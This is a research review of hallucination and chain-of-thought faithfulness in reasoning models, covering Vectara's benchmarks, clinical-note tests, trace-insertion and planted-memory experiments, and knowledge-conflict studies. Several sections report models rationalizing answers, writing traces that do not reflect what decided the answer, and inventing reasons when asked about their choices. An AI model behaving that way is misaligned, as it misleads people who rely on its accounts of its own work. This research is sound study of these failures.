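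For its leaderboard, Vectara had each model summarize about 1,000 articles. HHEM, the checking model that Nie and colleagues used to score reasoning steps, then compared each summary with its article and scored it from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (consistent). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do. A single added word can be enough to make a whole summary count.

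A follow-up post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, lists four pairs of models.

| Pair (ordinary model, then reasoning model) | Ordinary model's rate (%) | Reasoning model's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 3.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair. The last two gaps are about nine and five summaries out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, but the DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are far too large for that.

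The size of the gap also depends on the detector. Vectara rescored two of the pairs with a method from Google's FACTS project that uses large language models as judges. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

| Detector | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99 | 4.37 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99 | 3.09 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
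| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69 | 3.89 | 1.89 | 1.39 |

According to the AI judges, R1 hallucinated about one and a half times as often as V3, rather than almost four times as often, and o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more.

R1's typical summary was about as good as V3's, with a median HHEM score of 0.91 against 0.93. R1's mean was lower, at 0.82 against 0.92, because a minority of its summaries scored badly. V3's figures are not quite consistent. With a mean of 0.92 and Vectara's reported standard deviation of 0.06, at most about 2% of its scores could be below 0.5. Either Vectara used a different cut-off at the time or one of the numbers is wrong.

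Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. According to Vectara's *celebrating 2 million downloads of hhem*, its customers get an HHEM score with every query. High hallucination rates for popular models help sell this product, as does the claim that HHEM catches errors other detectors miss.

### Additions that readers accept

Many of R1's additions were true. In Vectara's first example, the article gives only the name of a show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. R1's summary correctly calls it "a South Korean television show", but the article doesn't mention the country.

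Another article describes a police search of a warehouse near Ashbourne, where officers found plants in "an elaborate grow house". R1 wrote "an elaborate cannabis grow house". In a third summary, R1 added "COVID-19", although the article gives case numbers as of 14 March without naming the disease. In a fourth, it described the film *Rio* as "animated".

These additions are all benign, but they don't all come from memory in the same way. The article gives only the film's title and the date of its sequel, so "animated" must have come from the model's memory. "Cannabis" is closer to an inference, because anyone who knows what a grow house is would guess the same. That guess could be wrong, since people can grow other plants indoors, and the error could matter if someone quoted the summary as evidence of what the police found.

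To find out how common such additions were, Vectara randomly sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then reviewed both summaries of each article.

| | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

About 72% of R1's hallucinated summaries were benign, compared with 37% of V3's, but Vectara's sampling distorts these figures. HHEM flagged R1 much more often, so the flagged summary must have been R1's in most of the 50 pairs. Based on the leaderboard rates, one would expect at least 39. The sample's count of 46 hallucinated R1 summaries out of 50 therefore greatly overstates how often R1 hallucinates. The sample also leaves out articles on which HHEM flagged both summaries. These may be the difficult ones, where models misread the text, so the true benign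 share could be lower. Vectara acknowledges that the R1 figure may be too high.

The last column is more informative. Although the sample was biased against R1, R1 had only one more harmful hallucination than V3. Most of the difference between the two models came from benign additions.

A rough calculation points the same way. If the shares in the sample held for all the flagged summaries, the rates without benign additions would be

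R1: 14.3% × 13/46 ≈ 4.0%

V3: 3.9% × 12/19 ≈ 2.5%.

The AI judges' rates average 3.8% for R1 and 2.6% for V3. The close match is partly luck because of how Vectara chose the sample, but it makes sense if the AI judges overlook benign additions.

Vectara's comparison of detectors suggests that they do. An AI judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human reviewers on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's. These figures probably come from the same 50 pairs, in which case a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 8% and 62%, so the simple judge detected almost nothing. When told to check each summary sentence by sentence, it agreed with the reviewers on 78% of R1's summaries.

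HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's, which Vectara presents as a reason to use it. The 88% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that flagged every R1 summary would have agreed with the reviewers on 92%.

HHEM did much worse on the difficult summaries that Bao and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, collected for *FaithBench*. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on acceptable summaries) was 56%, the same as GPT-4o's as a judge, while guessing would give 50%. The scores were low partly because Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable in this test, so a detector lost marks for flagging a word like "animated". Vectara's reviewers counted such additions as hallucinations.

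People also disagree about which additions are benign. In *FaithBench*, annotators agreed fairly well when a summary was clearly consistent or clearly bad, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). When they also had to separate out questionable cases, alpha fell to 0.58, even after they had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0. Other reviewers might therefore have split Vectara's 33 benign and 13 other summaries differently.

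### V3 with R1's reasoning

In the most direct test of whether R1's reasoning caused these additions, Vectara put the trace R1 had written for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate run, Vectara gave V3 no trace but added "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3 |
| V3 | 3.9 |
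| V3 with R1's trace | 3.3 |
| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5 |

When V3 was given R1's trace, HHEM flagged about 33 of its summaries, slightly fewer than when it had no trace. The small improvement could be chance, but the trace clearly had no large harmful effect. If the trace alone carried the additions into the summary, V3 should have done much worse with it, perhaps approaching R1's rate, which would mean well over 100 flagged summaries. This is strong evidence that the text of R1's trace isn't enough to produce R1's hallucination rate.

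The trace may still have affected R1's own summary, because V3 may have filtered out remembered facts that R1 would have kept. V3 received the trace in a prompt with an instruction to summarize, and may have checked it against the article as it would any other text. R1 wrote its summary as a continuation of its own trace, which doesn't require it to check what it has just written.

Vectara didn't report how often the traces contained the added facts. If R1's trace about *Weekly Idol* mentioned South Korea, V3 must have left it out, and whether a remembered fact reaches the summary would depend on which model writes the summary. If the trace didn't mention it, R1 added it while writing the summary. The transplant can't distinguish these cases, but counting the added facts in the traces would.

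There is also a missing condition. The experiment has two possible writers and two possible inputs, which makes four combinations, and Vectara tested three.

| Writer | No trace | R1's trace |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| R1 | not tested | 14.3% |

If R1 with an empty trace still hallucinated in about 14% of its summaries, the cause would be how training changed its writing, not the trace. If the rate fell to about 4%, the trace would matter, but only in combination with R1's own tendencies. DeepSeek has released R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run this test.

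Vectara hypothesises that R1 is "overhelping", or adding information that seems relevant even when the prompt tells it to keep to the source, and that DeepSeek's training method may be responsible. The transplant is better evidence for this training explanation than for the idea that reasoning traces are the cause, at least for this model.

V3's rate of 1.5% with step-by-step prompting is lower than its usual rate by more than chance would normally explain. Working through an article first may help a model stick to it, though this may not hold for models trained to reason. Vectara also doesn't give the summaries' length, and a shorter summary has less room for errors.

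### The leaderboard since November 2025

By late 2025, the best models' rates on the original leaderboard were so low that it hardly distinguished between them. In November, Vectara replaced it with a harder one that has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity texts, such as a passage from an electronic device's technical manual.

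The new prompt tells models to summarize using only the passage and says "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Both "animated" and "cannabis" would break these rules, so on this leaderboard even a benign addition violates the instructions. Summaries must be no longer than 20% of the original text. A model may decline to summarize an article that is unreadable or lacks enough content. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but reports the share of articles each model summarized, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hard ones.

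Rates rose for all models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, and Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest reasoning models, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Directly banning the use of internal knowledge evidently did not make these models' rates as low as those of the best models.

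The results are consistent with reasoning models adding more to their sources, but they are weak evidence that reasoning traces are the cause, because Vectara did not test the same model with and without reasoning. The errors may also be misreadings rather than additions from memory. Rates were higher for long and complex articles, which a model is more likely to misread. For example, a model could easily mix up two pins in a manual that lists which pins control which boot settings, and general knowledge is unlikely to have supplied the wrong pin. Without a human check like the one for R1, it is unclear how many of the new errors are remembered facts.

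HHEM still does the scoring, but Vectara has also developed an alternative, FaithJudge, because of weaknesses in existing detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge as an AI judge that works from a collection of hallucinations labelled by people. Those labelled examples should help it handle benign additions.

Few comparisons hold everything else constant. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports on hallucination in reasoning. They checked 58 of these for cases where a change improved a model's reasoning but made it less factually reliable, and found no comparison that showed this under matched conditions. Two studies from May 2026 do switch reasoning on and off in the same models, on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts.

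### Reading supplied facts and predicting from them

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in small artificial worlds where a program can supply the right answer to every question. One is a gridworld, a map of squares with walls, doors, keys and coloured balls, which the model receives as text. The others use chess positions and the records of software agents working in a command-line terminal. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is false in that world.

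Perceptual questions are about something the text states directly, such as the colour of the ball on a given square. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as which squares someone could still cross after a flood has spread. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for two Claude models, first without extended thinking and then with it.

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
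|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, perceptual | 2.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| Gridworld, causal | 19.7 → 24.0 | 20.1 → 25.2 |
| Gridworld, all types | 7.2 → 7.7 | 5.9 → 6.4 |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3 → 10.7 | 28.0 → 22.7 |
| Chess, causal | 49.0 → 44.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 |
| Chess, all types | 39.7 → 19.8 | 33.3 → 24.7 |

In the gridworld, thinking more than halved the already few errors in reading off facts, but it increased prediction errors by four or five percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a perceptual question has a clear answer that careful reading will find, whereas simulating the future gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. A lack of space is unlikely to explain the increase, since models had up to 16,000 tokens for thinking and 256 for the answer.

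The effect did not appear in the other two settings. In chess, thinking reduced causal errors slightly and perceptual errors by much more. In the terminal tasks, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest setting, and GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% to 94.9% with some reasoning. In the terminal tasks, comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones probably overstates the benefit, because the ordinary models were limited to 256 tokens in total.

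Some of the terminal questions can't be answered from the record, as with the lighthouse page without a date, and the right response is to say that it is impossible to tell. On these questions, GPT-5.5 did worse at the low, medium and extra-high reasoning settings than with no reasoning, but did best at the high setting. There were only about 105 such questions, so this pattern may be partly noise. It gives some support to the earlier finding that reasoning can make models more willing to answer when they should abstain.

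*HalluWorld* mostly doesn't test claims from memory. Nobody has written about its gridworlds, so a model has few facts to recall about them, and its causal errors are mostly bad predictions. Only 21 of the 529 terminal questions test whether a model relies on what it learned about a piece of software in training instead of what the record shows. The benchmark is relevant here mainly because reasoning improved the reading of supplied facts in both the gridworld and chess. So if reasoning models add more outside material to summaries, it's probably not because reasoning makes them worse at reading.

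### Clinical notes

*When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) tests a task closer to everyday use, in which a model reads a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes a SOAP note. This is a standard medical record with sections for what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan. An invented symptom or test result could harm the patient, so the prompt tells the model to use only what the dialogue states and not to add normal examination findings, which doctors often include by habit.

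The study used 326 conversations, of which 250 were synthetic, 66 were role-played visits and 10 were mock consultations. Faisal ran GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B on all of them, with reasoning on and off and with retrieval on and off. With retrieval on, the system found one similar conversation in the training data and supplied it with its finished note as a model of style, and the prompt forbade copying facts from it. The dialogue being summarized is therefore the source document in all four conditions.

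Two AI judges scored each note from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average score changed when Faisal turned reasoning on.

| Model | GPT-5.4 mini as judge, no example | GPT-5.4 mini as judge, with example | Gemma-4-E4B as judge, no example | Gemma-4-E4B as judge, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.82 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
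| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.23 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4's notes much worse and barely changed those of the other two models, though Gemma gave slightly higher marks to notes written with reasoning, including its own. GPT-5.4's notes also lost the most on seven automatic measures of similarity to a reference note. The paper's title therefore matches the result for only one of the three models.

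GPT-5.4's average also depends heavily on just ten mock consultations, which make up a third of it because Faisal gave the three datasets equal weight. On those consultations, the score from the GPT-5.4 mini judge fell from 4.1 to 2.5 when the model had no example.

In Faisal's results for the 250 synthetic conversations, reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.31 under both judges when the model had no example, but by less than 0.1 when it had one. The example contains no facts about the patient, so it can only have helped with style, format or what to include. Invented facts therefore probably didn't cause most of the loss on these conversations. On the 66 role-played visits, reasoning lowered the score by 0.56 and 0.94 under the two judges, and the example didn't help.

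The scores can't show whether GPT-5.4 added things the patient and doctor never said, because a note could lose points for an invented finding, a missing symptom or poor organization. Faisal's judges had to list invented claims and missing facts separately for each note, but the paper reports only the overall scores. Counting the invented claims in those lists, with reasoning on and off, would be a much better test.

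## Whether the answer depends on what the trace says

The third link holds only if a recalled fact reaches the answer because the trace stated it. Researchers have tested this by altering the trace, removing it, or altering the model's memory, and checking whether the answer changes.

### What each test would show

Suppose that the lighthouse trace contains the remembered date 1887, and so does the answer.

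| What the experimenter does | If 1887 disappears from the answer | If 1887 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the date from the trace | The model was copying it from the trace | The model can supply the date without that sentence |
| Trains the model to remember 1891, but keeps the old trace | Memory affects the answer directly | The model was copying from the trace, or the training failed |
| Removes the whole trace | The trace helped in some way | The model adds the date anyway |

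Removing the whole trace is the crudest test, because it also removes the computation involved in writing it. The closed-book experiments found that filler text with no content can improve recall by itself. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which changing a relevant step should change the answer, while the same amount of extra computation without that content should not.

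*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes whether the answer matches the trace's conclusion from whether the model relied on the trace to produce the answer. The low rates of think-answer mismatch reported earlier measure only whether the answer matches the conclusion.

Tests that alter a model's memory can also mislead. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erased the information in single reasoning steps from the weights of four models, which often changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. But the models gave those answers without a trace, according to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). The test therefore shows that an answer draws on the same knowledge as a reasoning step, but not that the knowledge reached the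 answer through that step. If erasing 1887 removed it from an answer written without a trace, that would support the view that the model adds the date regardless of the trace.

### Misleading cues against planted memories

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang and colleagues altered both the trace and the memory of 11 open-weight reasoning models. They use "retrieval" to mean recall from the model's weights, not fetching documents.

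The team used only questions that a model had answered correctly. To alter the model's trace, they added a sentence in which a reliable expert recommends a wrong answer. To alter its memory, they fine-tuned it to give a particular wrong answer to the question. After fine-tuning, models that had to answer immediately gave the planted answer 87.5% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject.

The main tests were multiple-choice, but the paper gives its fullest figures for 400 open-ended questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each wrong answer prevailed. In the last three columns, the cue and the planted memory pointed to different wrong answers.

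| Model | Planted memory only | Cue only | Both, same wrong answer | Conflict: cue prevails | Conflict: memory prevails | Conflict: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 | 32.7 |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5 | 35.2 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 | 63.0 |

The cue alone changed more answers than the planted memory alone in all four models, and when the two conflicted, three of the four models followed the cue more often. The exception, R1-Qwen-7B, is surprising because it followed the cue 76.2% of the time and the planted memory only 5.9% in the paper's conflict test on maths and logic questions. The paper may have swapped two of this model's figures for the open-ended questions, since swapping them back would make its results resemble those of the other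 models.

The models gave the planted answers far less often when they reasoned first (at most 32%) than when they answered immediately. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but writing a trace seems to have led the models back to their original answers in most cases.

A planted answer that survived had not necessarily bypassed the trace. Asked where the Krebs cycle takes place, R1-Qwen-7B originally answered, correctly, the mitochondrial matrix. After the fine-tuning, it wrote several paragraphs of reasoning that ended with the intermembrane space. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, meaning that the model justifies an answer it has already recalled. The same trace would result if the planted memory had first appeared in the trace as a mistaken recollection and the model had then followed it, as in the third link.

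The conflict test is cleaner because the model wrote the trace before the fine-tuning and did not conclude in favour of the planted answer. Three models still answered from memory on 9% to 19% of the questions, so some remembered answers evidently don't depend on the trace.

The team also checked which answer the model favoured after each paragraph of its trace. When reasoning prevailed, the planted answer was likely at first but then lost ground to the original one, whereas the planted answer stayed ahead throughout when memory prevailed. In R1-Llama-8B, they traced this competition to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Copying those heads' activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

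### What shifts the balance

Models were least susceptible to both cues and planted memories in maths and logic, where they could check the steps. A recalled fact, such as a date, has no steps to check, so results from other subjects are probably a better guide for such facts. Larger models were also less susceptible than smaller ones to both cues and planted memories.

Distilled models followed both the cues and the planted memories more often than models that Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning. They also wrote more traces justifying the planted answer. The grouping is doubtful, however, because Wang and colleagues put the whole Qwen3 series in the reinforcement-learning group, whereas Yao and colleagues counted Qwen3-14B as distilled in the comparison of training routes described earlier.

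Further training of two distilled models gives better evidence because the comparison is between versions of the same model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the cue, and the percentage in which it followed the planted memory, when the two conflicted.

| Further training | R1-Llama-8B: cue / memory | R1-Qwen-7B: cue / memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 / 38.1 | 76.2 / 5.9 |
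| Fine-tuning on correct answers without reasoning | 39.2 / 31.1 | 73.5 / 7.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9 / 26.2 | 35.6 / 23.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with forgetting (FARL) | 19.7 / 23.4 | 29.5 / 20.1 |

Reinforcement learning does not always reduce memory's influence on the answer. It made R1-Llama-8B less likely to follow either the cue or the planted memory. In R1-Qwen-7B, it more than halved the rate at which the model followed the cue, but nearly quadrupled the rate at which the model followed the planted memory.

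FARL, the team's own method, adds steps that make the model unlearn memorized answers during training, so that the reward doesn't reinforce attempts in which the model recalled the answer and its reasoning contributed nothing. FARL gave the lowest rates for the cue in both models, though most of the improvement came from the ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper reports an overall reduction of 60.4% for R1-Qwen-7B, but its figures imply about 40%.

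### Inserted reasoning and what follows it

A model might discount an expert's recommendation because it is an odd thing to find in a trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences phrased as the model's own thoughts. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models included an expected item, such as Einstein, over 99% of the time. When the trace began with a reason to avoid that item, it appeared in only 7% to 14% of the Qwen models' answers and 26% to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, across 50 such lists.

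This experiment is closer to the lighthouse case than a multiple-choice question is, because the item is one detail among several. It shows that a trace can keep a well-remembered item out of an answer. It did not test whether a trace can also bring in an item that the model would otherwise have omitted.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted whole passages of flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote 7,186 of them, each leading to a particular wrong answer, for seven kinds of task. Twelve open-weight models continued from the flawed passage, and o3 then judged which answer each part of the output supported. A model counted as faithful on a question if it met two conditions:

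- Its reasoning, explanation and answer agreed with each other, both with and without the insertion. A later part could depart from an earlier one only if it identified the mistake.
- The insertion changed the position taken in the model's new reasoning or in its answer.

Han and colleagues scored only cases in which the flawed passage opposed the model's original position. On average, 50.3% of these were faithful. The rate ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It was lowest for code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%).

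Most failures violated the first condition after the insertion. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small tended to drop the flawed reasoning immediately without explaining why. The Qwen models and the distilled R1 models more often accepted it in their new reasoning and then gave a different explanation or answer. Only these later failures count against the third link, because something other than the trace's conclusion must have determined the answer.

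The score does not directly measure how often claims pass from trace to answer. If a model openly identifies the flaw, returns to its original reasoning and gives its original answer, it fails the second condition because neither position has changed. It counts as unfaithful even though its answer follows from its corrected reasoning.

Studies seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes models rely more on their reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does. In *RFEval*, however, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness of MiMo-7B from 60.1% to 46.3% and of Olmo-3-7B from 61.4% to 50.9%. Both findings could arise because models are harder to sway with inserted text after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues treat that resistance as confidence in the model's own reasoning, while *RFEval* can score it as a lack of causal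 influence. Neither experiment shows how much the model depends on sentences it wrote itself.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

A model may state a fact in its trace because the fact fits an answer it was already going to give. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in March 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, often by giving different release dates for the same film. Someone who read only one of the two traces would see a date followed by a sensible conclusion.

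The rate of such pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget, so the problem was rare in reasoning models. The test can detect the problem only when it makes the two answers inconsistent. The team acknowledges that rewording a question may instead change which date the model recalls, and that the answer may then really depend on that date. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

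Even a step that the model discusses at length may have no effect on its answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B judge whether requests to a music assistant were safe, and inserted a flawed step halfway through its trace. They tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with safety. When the insertion changed the model's decision, the pattern shifted and stayed shifted. When it didn't, the pattern jumped briefly and went back. The model acknowledged the flawed step in both cases, so a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the step changed the decision. The experiment covered only one small model and one concept.

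Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. When Hao and colleagues asked why the expected item was missing, the models usually invented a reason. When the inserted reason was plausible, Qwen3-8B reported it 14% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-235B 71%. For extreme reasons, such as hatred of humans, the rates were 1%, 5% and 18%.

Models may do better when asked only whether an answer came from a document or from memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, with thinking turned off in models that had it. After the model answered, they altered its stored record of the text so far and asked for the answer's source. Replacing or deleting the document's part of the record never changed the reply. Replacing the question and answer's part always did, when the new part came from a run with the same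 question and answer but a different document. The reply therefore depends on something stored while the model produced the answer, not on rereading the document.

The reply could still be inaccurate, because it might reflect whether a supporting document was present rather than whether the model used it. The team kept only runs in which the model named the expected source. If the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the expected source was the document, even though the model also knew the fact.

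### Traces written from documents

Li, Shi and Li (2026) ran the best test of a trace's influence when documents are present, in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They took multi-step questions with their supporting passages and made a second version of the passages, replacing the correct answer with an invented one throughout. They had a model write a trace from one version, then swapped in the other and asked for a final answer, so that the trace and the documents disagreed.

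They asked the model in two ways. In continuation, the trace came after the documents, in the model's own thinking block, and the model answered immediately. In a separate request, thinking was off, and the prompt contained the trace as ordinary text, followed by the documents. The table shows, in percent, whose answer the model gave on HotpotQA.

| Model | Continuation: trace / documents | Separate request: trace / documents |
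|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.4 / 24.0 | 15.9 / 78.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 77.6 / 13.6 | 19.8 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 14.1 | 34.0 / 60.1 |

A model continuing from its own trace mostly repeated the trace's conclusion, even when given a page that contradicted it. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the documents made no real difference, and it still followed the trace 73.6% of the time. When it instead reasoned from scratch over the current documents, it followed them 86.6% of the time.

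Vectara's transplant resembled the separate request, so it may well understate how strongly R1's trace influences R1's own summaries. Much of the difference between the two set-ups comes from the order of the text. When the trace came last in the separate request, Gemma4-E4B followed the documents only 37.8% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 28.8%, though gpt-oss-20b still followed them 70.8% of the time.

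Removing the trace would not have revealed any of this. When the trace and documents agreed, removing it lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups, although the model followed a conflicting trace more than four times as often in one set-up as in the other.

Most of a trace's benefit came from its last line. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, that line alone gave accuracy within 2.0 points of the full trace. The lighthouse trace ends "So Merrin, 1887", which puts the remembered date where it is most likely to pass into the answer. A date mentioned only midway through the trace might not reach the answer.

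Models also seem more likely to follow a trace that agrees with their memory. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b followed traces containing the invented answer 61.7% of the time and traces containing the original answer, which it may have known, 77.1% of the time. The edited passages sometimes still hinted at the original answer, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, memory should give the same support to a claim that the model recalled.

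These results favour the third link, with two reservations. The conclusions in these traces came from documents, and a model may rely on them more than on a date introduced with "I recall". The experiment also kept only traces with an explicit answer. Models sometimes mention a conflict with a document in the trace but leave it out of the answer, as the next section discusses.

*RFEval* also includes a task in which models answer questions about a passage of medical research. Average faithfulness on this task was 51.7%, close to the overall figure, but individual models ranged from 13.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 81.7% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Super.

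Other researchers alter the documents instead of the trace. *DocTrace* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, changed its answer in 82.8% of cases when its developers masked the evidence it had cited, and in 9.6% when they masked the same amount of uncited evidence. The answers that stayed the same without their cited evidence could have come from memory or from another part of the document.

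None of these experiments tests whether a cited answer keeps a remembered fact after that fact is deleted from a trace written with retrieved pages available. Most use short questions without documents, and even the test by Li, Shi and Li asks for a single short answer, which is normally also the conclusion of the trace. A cited paragraph contains many details that the trace's conclusion doesn't need to mention. Those details might be lost between trace and answer more often than these figures suggest, or the model might supply them from memory as it writes the answer.

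## When documents contradict memory: reasoning on and off

When a retrieved page and a model's memory agree, you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, gave four models the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The models passed 90% to 96% of the questions with the passage and 52% to 62% without it, so the passage may have contributed nothing on more than half of the questions.

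In a knowledge conflict, a document contradicts the model's memory, so the answer shows which of the two the model used. If a page gives Sydney as Australia's capital and the model has learned that it is Canberra, "Sydney" must have come from the page and "Canberra" from memory. If reasoning makes models draw more on memory even when they have documents, they should answer "Canberra" more often with reasoning on.

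Or also proposes a measure that does not need a conflict. It compares how uncertain the model is about the correct answer with and without the passage. If the answer has k tokens, and the model gives each of them the probability P, the uncertainty is

S = −(1/k) × Σ log P,

and the score is the share of the uncertainty that the passage removes:

(S without passage − S with passage) / S without passage.

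If the answer is a single token and the passage raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.9, S falls from 1.61 to 0.11, which gives a score of about 0.93. The score becomes unreliable when the model already gives the answer a high probability without the passage, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the average score was −7,779 until Or limited each score to between 0 and 1. The measure therefore works worst on well-remembered facts, which are the ones that matter here.

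### The standard experiment

Most conflict studies have four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without documents and record its answer.
2. Write a document that supports a different answer.
3. Give the model the document and the question together.
4. Score the new answer as matching the document, matching the model's earlier answer, or matching neither.

The first step needs care, because a model that does not know a fact has no memory for the document to contradict. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it for several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. Assuming that a model knows a fact because the subject is famous is riskier. In one of the studies below, which used questions about famous people and works, 46% of the answers that followed a document against instructions were about facts the model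 had got wrong beforehand.

Scoring can also go wrong, because many teams use a language model as the judge and its own knowledge can affect its judgments. Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 50 answers and found that it agreed with a human annotator less well than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). In one case, the answer correctly repeated a passage's bad advice about toothache, such as rubbing motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was only to report what the passage contained.

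The largest gap in the design is that it leaves out claims that the document doesn't address. When a document contradicts the model's memory, the model has to choose between two answers. But the lighthouse page gives no date, so a model can accept everything on the page and still add 1887 from memory. A model that never contradicts its documents could therefore add remembered details to every answer.

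How often a model follows a document that contradicts its memory does not always predict how much it adds from memory when summarising. According to Vectara's detector, DeepSeek's R1 added far more outside detail to its summaries than V3 did. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the same two models answered 100 Natural Questions, each accompanied by a passage containing a false answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Both models gave the false answer 78% of the time.

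### How often models follow a contrary document

Models usually accept a document that contradicts their memory when it is coherent and nothing else in the context competes with it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model's own answer was already in the conversation and the false sentence was presented as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

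The subject's popularity also matters in that second set-up. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 84.6% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and on 53.8% of those about the most-viewed. Retrieved text is therefore most likely to override the model's memory on obscure subjects, where that memory is weakest.

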